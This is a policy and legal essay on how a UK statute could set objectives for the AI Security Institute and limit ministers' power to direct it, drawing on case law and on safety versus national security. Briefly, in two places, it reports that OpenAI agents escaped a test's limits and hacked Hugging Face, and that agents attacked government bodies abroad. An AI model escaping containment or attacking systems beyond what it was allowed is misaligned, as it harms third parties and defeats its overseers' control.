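# Statutory objectives and ministerial direction for a UK frontier AI body

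## What is the AI Security Institute, and who controls it now?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government's research and testing organisation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its staff test models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often before the public can use them. They look for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon, for ways around developers' safeguards, and for signs that people could lose control of a model. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and both of his Labour successors as prime minister have kept it.

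Parliament has never passed an Act about AISI. Its purposes come from policy papers, speeches and letters, and a minister can change them with another speech or letter. Labour promised a law on frontier AI in 2024 and has yet to produce one. Such a law could give AISI or a successor purposes that only Parliament can change, and limit what ministers may tell it to do.

### What AISI does, and with what

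The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the closest thing AISI has to a charter. The department gave the new body a mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and three initial jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and moving information between governments, companies and researchers. Both safety and security were in scope. The department also said that AISI would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

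In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from industry and academic laboratories. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing and more than £15 million to award in research grants. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the October 2026 Budget will give AISI a further £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards, nearly two years' worth of its earlier funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chairs the institute. It has an advisory board that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but ministers make the decisions.

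Despite this funding, AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and changing that would take legislation. The leading companies mostly cooperated until September 2026, so this could seem a technicality. Then Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The White House seems to have prompted this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that it had asked the companies to hold models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and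 the US government to keep AISI's access, and that AISI's scientists were now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

So the companies, and through them the US government, have influence over AISI's work as well as British ministers. It is unclear how much a statutory power of access would have helped in September, because the companies would have faced a British legal demand and a conflicting request from the US government, and they are based in the US. Diplomacy ended the problem, as far as anyone has said in public.

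### Why ministers need no power to direct it

A power of direction is a minister's legal power to order a body to do something or not to do it. Ministers need this power when the body is legally separate from them. AISI is not legally separate, as its website calls it a directorate, meaning a division of a government department, and in law a department's civil servants act for the minister in charge.

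The leading case is *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, from 1943. The government had requisitioned a food company's factory in wartime, and the company objected that an official had made the decision and the minister had never considered it. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was the minister's decision, and that the minister was accountable to Parliament for it. By the same reasoning, if the actions of AISI's staff are the minister's actions, the minister can tell them to do something else.

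Ministers' control over AISI has one real legal limit. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires a civil service code under which officials must act with honesty, objectivity and impartiality. The code protects AISI's findings much better than its choice of what to test. A minister could not properly tell AISI's scientists to misreport a result, but could tell AISI to stop testing models for a particular risk.

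In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute and set new priorities for it without a bill or a vote, neither of which the law required. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he informed Parliament. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from any country, open or closed, and that he had launched a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

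The change narrowed the institute's purpose, at least on paper. In his written statement of the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) maintained that the new name fitted the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which the department listed societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy, as one of four likely areas for early evaluations.

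The institute's research may well have changed less than its new name suggested. Kyle warned that risks might come from the models as well as from people misusing them, which is a safety concern in the older sense. More than a year later, AISI still listed alignment (whether systems behave as intended), human control of AI systems and the influence of AI on people's views among its research areas. There is also a reasonable case for Kyle's decision. Other teams in his department were already working on bias, security threats were growing, and a minister who answers to Parliament for a publicly funded team ought to be able to direct it to what seems most urgent. He was also able to make the change in ten days, while a new statute would have taken many months.

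But the next minister can do the same, in any direction. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to help build a British industry of firms that test and certify AI systems. They observe that this would go beyond its present remit as a security research body and would need "a conscious political decision" to widen its mandate. Such a decision would be enough on its own.

### Where AISI sits since July 2026

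Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI since its founding. AISI moved to a new unit around Number 10, while the business department took over frontier and emerging technologies and AI adoption, and the culture department took over the government's AI incubator (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

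Official documents differ slightly on which office is now responsible for AISI. On 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) said responsibility was moving to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, a government press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), said it was moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two accounts are compatible because the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet is a new structure that includes Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office.

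In October, the AI Security Institute's homepage still described it as a directorate of the science department. On 30 November, four months after Burnham had announced the department's end, the institute's directors announced their letter to him on a page whose footer gave the same description.

The website is most likely out of date, because the Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and issued Narayan's October statement on AISI's work. It is harder to establish when the transfer formally took effect, but the date hardly matters to the question of control, since ministers in the Cabinet Office can instruct a directorate just as ministers in the science department could.

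The office that houses AISI now also houses a new AI Taskforce, whose remit is to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity". Narayan leads the Taskforce, and Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to the prime minister. Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, is also the Taskforce's security adviser. There is no sign so far that these ties have drawn AISI away from testing for danger, but such a shift would not require a change in the law.

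### The bill that has not come

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the intention in vaguer terms, and the list of bills published with it had no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle said at a Financial Times conference that he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. By the summer of 2025 ministers had delayed the bill to a later session of Parliament and were discussing a broader one that would also cover copyright.

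Pressure returned in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne a week later that the safety and security of the British people was the government's "overriding priority" and that it was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration, but he promised no bill. In his October statement, he said that AISI would help plan the government's response when AI agents cause serious harm, and that ministers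 were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, against AI risks.

On 29 November AISI's two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors' main conclusion was that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times (2026), *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace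 human control, calls for global action*).

Burnham then set out four principles, which he wants the G20 countries to adopt in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact":

- People can control AI systems at every level, and can tell when one is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
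- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would bind developers if they were law, but for now the government is only making requests. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asks the companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. His office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said the government would pass the cyber bill, but it did not announce a frontier AI bill.

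The same statement expanded AISI's role beyond testing and research, again by announcement alone. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and to open its expertise to other countries. Burnham also used his control over AISI to draw attention to a warning, by asking it to publish the directors' letter. A prime minister who found such a letter inconvenient could have left it unpublished, and AISI's directors have no statutory duty to publish that they could cite in response.

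### The terms, and the two questions

AISI has a mission and jobs to do, but it currently has no statutory objectives, functions, powers or duties. An Act of Parliament setting up a frontier AI body could give it all four. A statutory objective is a purpose that the body must pursue when it uses its powers, such as reducing serious risks from frontier AI. Its functions are the tasks that the Act assigns to it, such as testing models. A power allows the body to do something, such as demand a model from a developer, but doesn't require it to. If the Act gave the body a duty, such as publishing a report every year, it would break the law by not doing so.

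An arm's-length body is a public body that carries out its functions with some independence from ministers. Some, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, are corporations that Parliament created by statute, with their own legal identity. Others are executive agencies, such as the one that issues driving licences, which remain legally part of a department. Kyle's 2024 plan to put AISI at arm's length could therefore have made it much more independent or only slightly more so, depending on the form he chose.

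Anyone drafting the Act must first decide what purposes to put in it. Safety and national security are the obvious candidates, though the episode of 2025 suggests they are not quite the same. Ministers also want innovation and growth from AI, and could ask for the Act to include these, either alongside safety or ranked below it. Narayan's phrase "overriding priority", from a letter about policy in general, is the closest the government has come to a ranking.

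The second question is how much control ministers should keep once the Act is in force. They answer to Parliament and the voters, they see secret intelligence, and their diplomacy got AISI its access back in October. But a body that tests products the government has large economic hopes for will sometimes have unwelcome findings to report.

The body's statutory objectives and ministers' power to direct it have to be decided together. If a minister can order the body to work on something else, giving it a single clear objective achieves little. Banning such orders won't help much either if the objectives are so many and loosely worded that almost any instruction would fit one of them.

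## What does an objective in a statute change?

When Peter Kyle changed AISI's priorities in 2025, nobody could have challenged him in court for departing from its statutory purpose, because no Act had given it one. A statutory objective would make such a challenge possible, and whether it succeeded would depend largely on the verb used in the objective. A body that must "secure" safety has a much heavier duty than one that must "have regard to" it, though a minister could describe either duty as putting safety into law.

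### The limit on every power

A public body may use a power only for the purposes for which Parliament gave it, even where the Act has no objectives clause. The leading authority is *Padfield and Others v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food and Others* (1968), a case about milk prices decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

Dairy farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to a Milk Marketing Board, which paid a different price in each of eleven regions. Farmers in the south-east got 1.19 pence a gallon more than those in the far west. The south-eastern farmers thought the gap should be about 3½ pence, because transport costs had risen a lot since the Board set it. But they could not win a vote on the Board, where most members came from regions that would have lost money. So they complained to the minister of agriculture, who could send complaints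 to a committee of investigation under the Agricultural Marketing Act 1958. He refused to send theirs. An official told them that the minister had "unfettered discretion", and an earlier letter had explained that if the committee sided with the farmers, people would expect him to act on its report.

Lord Reid accepted that the minister could turn some complaints away, such as frivolous ones. But Parliament had given him the discretion so that he would use it "to promote the policy and objects of the Act", and the courts had to work those out by reading the Act as a whole. The complaints procedure existed to protect people whom the Board's majority might harm. The minister was defeating that purpose by refusing, for the reasons he gave, to refer a genuine and substantial complaint.

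The farmers won, and the minister had to consider their complaint again. It went to the committee, which upheld it, but the government lawfully declined to act on the committee's report. Lord Reid had written that at that stage a minister would answer to Parliament for the decision and "the Court cannot interfere".

The Court of Appeal took the same approach to television licences in *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office*. The Home Office's power to revoke licences had no express limits. It threatened to revoke the licences of people who had bought them for £12 shortly before the price rose to £18, unless they paid the other £6. The court held that this was an abuse of the power, because Parliament had not authorised the Home Office to raise money in that way.

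Suppose an Act lets a frontier AI body demand a model from a developer to test it for dangers. If ministers told the body to use this power to learn a foreign company's methods and pass them to British firms, the company would have a good case against the body. An objectives clause limited to safety would make the case easier, since a judge would not have to infer the power's purpose. But if the clause also listed the growth of the British AI industry, the company's case would be weaker. Adding an objective can widen what a body may do as well as what it must do. *Designing purpose provisions and statements of principle*, from New Zealand's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, warns that purpose clauses affect the nature of the powers and duties in an Act, so drafters should include one only if it does something useful.

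Ministers who dislike a statutory purpose can still ask Parliament to change it. In 2010 the housebuilder Cala Homes persuaded the High Court that a minister could not scrap all of England's regional planning strategies by using a power in the Act that provided for them. The government then told planners to take account of its plan to abolish the strategies through new legislation. Cala challenged that too, but lost in 2011. Dobson, in *Threads of Steel*, attributes this result to a fine evaluation of the Padfield principles.

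### From "must secure" to "may consider"

The table sets out five common wordings, roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Wording | What a court would ask | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| "must secure" | Has the body brought the result about? | The result is missing, even if the body tried |
| "must seek to achieve" | Did the body pursue the result, and justify any decision that conflicts with it? | Acting against the aim without considering or explaining why |
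| "must, so far as reasonably possible, advance" | Could the body reasonably have done more? | Passing over a reasonable step for no good reason |
| "must have regard to" | Did the body understand the matter and genuinely consider it before deciding? | Ignoring it, misunderstanding it, or adding it to the file afterwards |
| "may consider" | Was it irrational to leave the matter out? | Almost nothing |

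"Must secure" works best for a result that can be measured. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Common Legislative Solutions* (2025), a guide from the lawyers who draft government bills, makes a similar distinction. If the objective is a specific target, it may make sense to require someone to achieve it, or to endeavour to. If the objective is less certain, such as promoting a social aim, it may be better to require a strategy and attach the legal duty to that. "Must secure" is therefore less well suited to safety from frontier AI, which is hard to measure and which a body that only tests models could not deliver alone.

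Courts also soften broad duties of this kind. Around 1990, the Inner London Education Authority had too few school places in Tower Hamlets, despite its duty to secure enough schools. The High Court called the duty a "target duty" and held that the shortage was not in itself a breach if the authority was doing what it reasonably could. On this reading, "must secure" means something quite close to "must seek to achieve".

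The best evidence on the effect of "seek" comes from planning law, where Parliament recently changed the verb in a duty but kept its purpose. Until December 2023, public bodies in England had to "have regard to" conserving protected landscapes when a decision affected one. Now they "must seek to further" that purpose. In November 2024 the housing secretary approved 165 homes in the High Weald, a protected landscape, while accepting that they would do some harm. A countryside charity argued that she had to refuse, because nobody can seek to further conservation by approving harm.

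Mr Justice Mould dismissed the claim in the High Court's *Campaign for the Protection of Rural England v Secretary of State* (2025). He held that Parliament could make any harm to a landscape decisive, but only in clear language. A duty to seek to further a purpose does not require anyone to fulfil it. But the new wording does require more than weighing conservation alongside everything else. A decision-maker has to work out whether a proposal conflicts with the purpose and, if it does, explain why approval is still justified. That may mean looking for ways to reduce the harm or make up for it. The housing secretary had done enough because she gave the harm great weight, but found it limited and the need for the homes compelling.

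In a case about Dedham Vale, another protected landscape, however, a minister had ignored the duty when making a screening decision, which settles whether a project needs an environmental assessment. Landmark Chambers' *Secretary of State concedes early legal challenge on new protected landscapes duty* records that the minister conceded an error of law.

If Parliament wants to stop something, it can prohibit it. Mould pointed to the Habitats Regulations 2017, under which an authority may approve a project that threatens certain wildlife sites only once it has established that the project will not harm the site's integrity. There is an exception for projects with no alternative and an overriding public interest. An AI Act could treat a particular decision the same way, for instance by forbidding the body to certify a model it had not tested.

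The Act also lets ministers make regulations about how to comply with the landscape duty, including what an authority must or must not do. Ministers had made none by the time of the High Weald judgment. A similar clause in an AI Act would let ministers fill in the meaning of an objective after Parliament had voted for it.

"So far as reasonably possible, advance" arguably belongs above "seek to achieve" in the table, since it requires every reasonable step, not only an effort. The nearest familiar phrase is in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) explains that courts take this to mean an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That strict test applies to employers, who face inspectors and prosecutions.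 A judge reviewing a regulator's choices would probably allow it more discretion. The phrase is also less settled than its age suggests, because ministers plan to define proportionality in legislation for the nuclear industry.

### "Have regard" in court

The leading recent judgment on a duty to have regard came from a dispute over expanding Heathrow airport. Under the Planning Act 2008, a minister who sets national policy on major infrastructure must act with the objective of contributing to sustainable development, and must have regard to the desirability of mitigating climate change. In June 2018 the transport secretary adopted a policy supporting a third runway. Friends of the Earth argued that he had acted unlawfully by not taking into account the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty the UK had ratified in 2016, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

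The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *R (FoE Ltd) v Transport Secretary* (2021). It distinguished between matters that a statute requires a decision-maker to consider, matters that it forbids them to consider, and matters that it leaves to their judgement. The transport secretary had to consider climate change, but he had to consider the Paris Agreement separately only if it was so obviously relevant that leaving it out would be irrational. He had in fact considered it. His officials had followed the Climate Change Committee, the government's independent advisers, who thought the UK's existing carbon targets were compatible with the agreement for the time being. He had decided to give the agreement no further weight, and the court found that plainly rational.

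Challengers do sometimes win. In *Bracking v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed a minister's decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people to live in their own homes. Equality law required the minister to have "due regard" to disabled people's opportunities, and the court found too little evidence that officials had told her how badly the closure would affect some of them. The government took the decision again with a fuller briefing and the fund closed in 2015, so the claimants, like the dairy farmers, won in court but did not get what they wanted.

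Courts normally let the decision-maker choose how much weight to give each consideration, and step in only if that choice is irrational. This is partly because Parliament gave the decision to a minister or a regulator, and a judge who reweighed everything would be taking it over. Judges also know less about the subject. In the Heathrow case, it helped the transport secretary that his view rested on expert advice. So if an AI body's scientists decided that a model's skill at hacking deserved more attention than its tendency to mislead users, a judge would be very unlikely to overrule them.

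Bell and Fisher argue in *The Heathrow Case in the Supreme Court* that the justices could have engaged more explicitly with the legal issues that climate legislation raises. If courts did this with technical statutes more generally, a duty to have regard might gain some force, but nobody drafting an AI Act should count on it.

The words "may consider" in a statute create no duty, but they allow a body to consider something it would otherwise have to ignore. For example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation has five statutory purposes, which cover safety, security, safeguards and the transport of radioactive material. According to the UK government, these purposes prevent the regulator from considering the wider social benefits of nuclear power, and in March 2026 ministers promised a law to change that.

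It is less clear how strong the new law will be. In the summary of their plan, ministers promised the regulator "a statutory objective to further" the government's goals on growth, climate and national security, but later in the document they promised an "ability to consider" them. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, wrote to the industry about "an explicit secondary mandate to support" similar goals. A regulator with an objective to further growth has to pursue it, while one that is merely able to consider growth can ignore it. A court would read the three phrases differently, even if ministers meant the same thing each time.

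### Ranking the objectives

If an Act has several objectives, they will sometimes conflict and someone will have to choose between them. Parliament can reduce the problem by giving the body one main objective, so that other aims count only where they serve it. But a single objective can contain several others. "Sustainable development" in the Planning Act has environmental, economic and social elements, and the UK Supreme Court noted that a minister has to balance them for a project like a new runway. An objective to promote "responsible AI" would have the same problem, because the body could favour either caution or rapid adoption and claim to be meeting it.

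Parliament can also rank objectives as primary and secondary. Under a strict ranking, the body advances the secondary objective only as far as the primary one allows. The UK's financial regulators have a secondary growth objective of this type. National parks law ranks its objectives less strictly. The parks exist for conservation and public enjoyment, and where the two conflict, public bodies must attach "greater weight" to conservation. The High Court considered this rule in 2025, in a case that the campaign group Friends of the Lake District brought against the park authority. LexisNexis' *High Court affirms balanced Sandford principle* (2025) explains that greater weight is not an automatic veto, so a large enough benefit to the public can still outweigh a small loss to conservation.

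Both versions matter only once the body accepts that safety and growth are in conflict in a given case. A regulator that always believed the two went together would never have to put safety first, however firmly the Act ranked it above growth. Ministers often say that they do go together, because people buy products they trust, and this may well be true much of the time.

If a statute lists objectives without ranking them, the body balances them case by case. Most planning decisions work this way because, as the High Court noted, the planning Acts give no single factor decisive weight. This flexibility is useful in a field that changes as quickly as AI. But courts will rarely question the balance, so it will tend to reflect the views of whoever has the most influence over the body. If ministers appoint its board and set its budget, they will often have the most influence, and they could redirect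 the body just by stressing a different objective.

### Are objectives just symbolic?

The cases so far give good reasons to doubt that a statutory objective changes many decisions. A decision-maker who keeps good records can usually still do what it wanted to do, and the High Weald development kept its planning permission despite the stronger duty. Government drafters know that some provisions work mainly through political pressure. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel lists "soft" accountability among the reasons for putting a strategy into law, where ministers or officials may be criticised for failing to deliver it but face no legal penalty. Even supporters of the landscape duty are disappointed so far. The National Landscapes Association's *Is it time to implement the protected landscapes duty properly?* describes the duty's potential as "as-yet untapped".

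But the people who had to apply the duty, or pay for its effects, treated it as more than symbolic. Campaign for National Parks' *7 things we learnt from the High Court about National Parks* (2025) calls the new verb "a small change in words", but it had considerable effects on legal advice. The law firm Stephens Scown says that Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, suggested that reducing harm was not enough and that planning authorities had to pursue improvements, which seemed to go further than the environment department's own advice. According to TLT's *Infrastructure planning blog 42*, some people took the duty to mean that developers must pay compensation wherever a project might affect a protected landscape, which the government's nuclear review likened to an indirect tax.

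The review recommended going back to "have regard to", as 39 Essex Chambers' *Going nuclear* explains. Ministers kept the stronger verb, but promised to legislate so that developers of major infrastructure would not have to pay compensation to comply. They would be unlikely to do this if the words had no effect. The nuclear industry takes the wording of its regulator's purposes just as seriously. The head of the Nuclear Industry Association called the planned change to those purposes "essential to build at the pace we need".

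This is good evidence that a duty can change advice, costs and paperwork, but much weaker evidence that it changes results. None of it shows that the landscapes are in better condition.

A statutory objective would change what an AI body has to justify in writing. The housing secretary's decision letter on the High Weald dealt directly with the landscape duty, because the decision would not otherwise have survived in court. Similarly, if managers proposed to move half of an AI body's testers to export promotion, their board paper would have to explain how the move served a safety objective. The body's lawyers would have to be willing to defend that explanation. So would its finance director, because a statutory body cannot lawfully spend money outside its functions.

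Courts would probably play a smaller part than they do in planning, where neighbours and charities can read the decisions they want to challenge. Much of AISI's testing is confidential, so outsiders might never learn that a similar body had dropped a line of work. Developers would know more, but they would be more likely to sue over excessive demands than over too little testing. A safety objective could therefore be easier to enforce against a body that did too much than against one that did too little.

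Parliament is better placed to notice if the body is too timid, provided it gets the information. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel suggests anyone setting up a statutory body should consider requiring annual plans, annual reports on how it has carried out its functions, and audits of its effectiveness. Chi Onwurah's committee could then compare the body's work with a purpose that ministers could not rewrite.

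## Should the law name safety, national security or both?

Safety and national security would be separate purposes in an Act, and they cover different harms. Ministers often say "safety and security" as if it were one thing, as Narayan did in his letter about the government's overriding priority. Safety includes nearly everything that national security does, plus many harms that hurt ordinary people without threatening the country. The choice also affects what a body publishes and how closely judges examine its decisions.

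### What each word covers

The government defines AI safety broadly. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that ministers take the term to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate". Rough adds that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

National security has no agreed definition. Parliament left the term undefined in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block company takeovers. In ordinary use, the term means protecting the state, or the population as a whole, from threats such as terrorism, espionage and attack by another country. A body whose only objective was national security would therefore rely on ministers to decide much of what that objective meant.

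The table applies the two meanings to the harms that people most often raise. Some of the entries are arguable.

| Harm | Safety? | National security? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon or a major cyber-attack | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Yes | If it could seriously damage the country |
| Crime, such as fraud or child sexual abuse | Yes | Rarely, since the victims are mostly individuals |
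| Accidents, such as a fault in a system that controls machinery | Yes | Only if an essential service fails |
| Discrimination | Only on a broad reading | No |
| Harm to users, such as a chatbot that worsens someone's depression | Yes, if the Act covers psychological harm | No |

Loss of control is the hardest case, because there may be no enemy. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the attacker was software and the victim was a private company. A safety body could clearly have investigated, while a national security body would have had to argue that the incident showed a threat to the UK. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) also describes reports of agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada, and a similar attack on a British department would surely count as a national security matter. Whether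 a fault fell within a national security body's purpose could therefore depend on whose computers the agent reached.

Careful drafting can bring some safety risks under a national security law. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of AI more capable than people, has written an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that treats loss of control as a security threat by definition. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It also restricts skills that might lead to such a system, including manipulating people into acts that cause serious psychological harm. Most people would call that a question of user safety, but the bill restricts the skill as a sign of approaching superintelligence. An AI agent that wiped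 a hospital's records by mistake would probably fall outside the bill's definition, even if many patients suffered.

A safety objective has the opposite problem of being too broad. A body required to prevent every kind of harm from AI could spend its whole budget on one kind and still be within its purpose. An Act could deal with this by limiting the objective to preventing serious harm to the public from misuse, accidents and loss of control.

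Even then, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the business department, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Parliament could reasonably settle the kinds of harm in the Act, but it would struggle to set thresholds there because the tests and the models change every few months.

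### The argument over the 2025 change

The government gave several reasons for preferring "security" when it renamed AISI. Kyle wrote to Onwurah that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also thought the new name matched what the public would expect of such an organisation. Work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* added an economic argument, presenting a stronger institute as a way to raise public confidence in AI so that more people would use it.

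Events have since supported Kyle's point about the threat. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

Kyle's "security" was much wider than national security, though. It included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are crimes against individuals, as well as risks from the models themselves. In practice he kept the most serious harms, whoever or whatever caused them, and dropped bias and freedom of speech. A statute that named only national security would be narrower than the policy it was meant to enact.

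UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who accepted that national security was an essential duty of government but was "deeply concerned" about the removal of bias from the institute's remit. The critic wanted the government to keep studying AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. In a Commons debate in December 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate*, an MP asked ministers to give safety and security equal importance.

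Kyle's answer, that other teams would deal with bias, is fair but incomplete. AISI's expertise is in testing models for dangerous abilities, and it would be odd to make it responsible for every AI system that sorts job applications. But the other teams had no statutory duty to continue their work, and there was much less money outside AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, universities and charities, compared £400 million for AISI to the end of the decade with £10 million to build up existing regulators' capabilities.

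The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is often critical of the industry, made a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that AISI might examine the risks of using frontier AI in defence. These systems have their own cyber vulnerabilities, and an adversary might be able to extract their sensitive training data. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to the systems being declared safe before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of the industry.

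There is no public sign that AISI has approved any system for the armed forces without proper scrutiny, and under its founding paper it does not declare systems safe at all. The press release announcing its new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, although a separate unit had arranged the partnership. Khlaaf's warning is best read as one about incentives, and it applies more strongly to a statute. If the law gives a body the purpose of strengthening national security, either helping the armed forces to adopt AI quickly or telling them to wait could count as pursuing that purpose. A body with a duty to reduce serious harm from AI would have a clearer reason to say that a system was not ready.

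### What follows from the choice

A national security objective would restrict testing less than the table suggests, because one test can serve both safety and national security. If AISI's staff measure how well a model breaks into a computer network, they learn what a criminal could do with it and what the model might do if people lost control of it. The restrictions would fall on tests for discrimination and harm to users. If the body's only purpose was national security, a developer could rely on the *Padfield* rule to refuse to hand over a model for a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

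A safety body would normally publish its findings unless it had a reason not to, because people who use a product need to know if it is unsafe. It would still have to withhold some information, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. A security body would tend to keep information secret by default, and the law would make that easier. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, public bodies can withhold information if national security requires it, and a certificate signed by a senior minister is conclusive evidence that it does, subject to an appeal. The Act also exempts any information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, without a public interest test.

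The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, and AISI already works closely with it. Baroness Lloyd, then a minister, told the Lords in June 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models, and that the government shared findings from its research with the Home Office, the centre and other security organisations (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). This sharing is useful, but the more of its work a body does jointly with GCHQ, the less of it the public will have a right to see.

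Judges already leave most technical judgements to experts, as they did over Heathrow. On national security they go further, and give great weight to ministers' views. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government banned national trade unions at GCHQ without consulting them. The House of Lords held that ministers would normally have had to consult, but that national security outweighed this. The judges still required evidence that security was the real reason. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled against Shamima Begum, who had left Britain at 15 to join Islamic State and wanted to return to challenge the loss of her citizenship. It criticised the Court of Appeal for putting its own view of what national security required above the Home Secretary's.

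This deference might help an AI body. If the body had to stop a dangerous release within hours, the developer's lawyers would struggle to persuade a judge to intervene. But a charity would find it equally hard to challenge a decision to stop testing for some risk, and the court might hear part of the evidence in secret. It is less clear how much deference an arm's-length body would get in its own right. Judges defer partly because ministers answer to Parliament for the country's security, so the body might need a minister's support to receive it.

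A security purpose would bring the body closer to the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies. Kyle's letter shows that AISI was already working with most of them, including the defence ministry's science laboratory. A safety purpose would fit better with the business department and the existing regulators. The choice could also affect who checks the body's work. Commons select committees mostly question witnesses in public, while the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, mostly meets in private. The prime minister can also keep sensitive material out of that committee's reports.

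**Foreign developers.** The leading companies are American, and they might hesitate to give an unreleased model to a body whose legal purpose was British national security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker on technical questions, partly because neither of the two AI superpowers created it. That would be harder for a body that looked like part of the intelligence services. But close security ties with the US might help a British tester the next time the White House asks companies to hold models back. The September dispute doesn't settle the question, because AISI already had "security" in its name when the companies withheld their models.

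### How the nuclear regulator's Act names both

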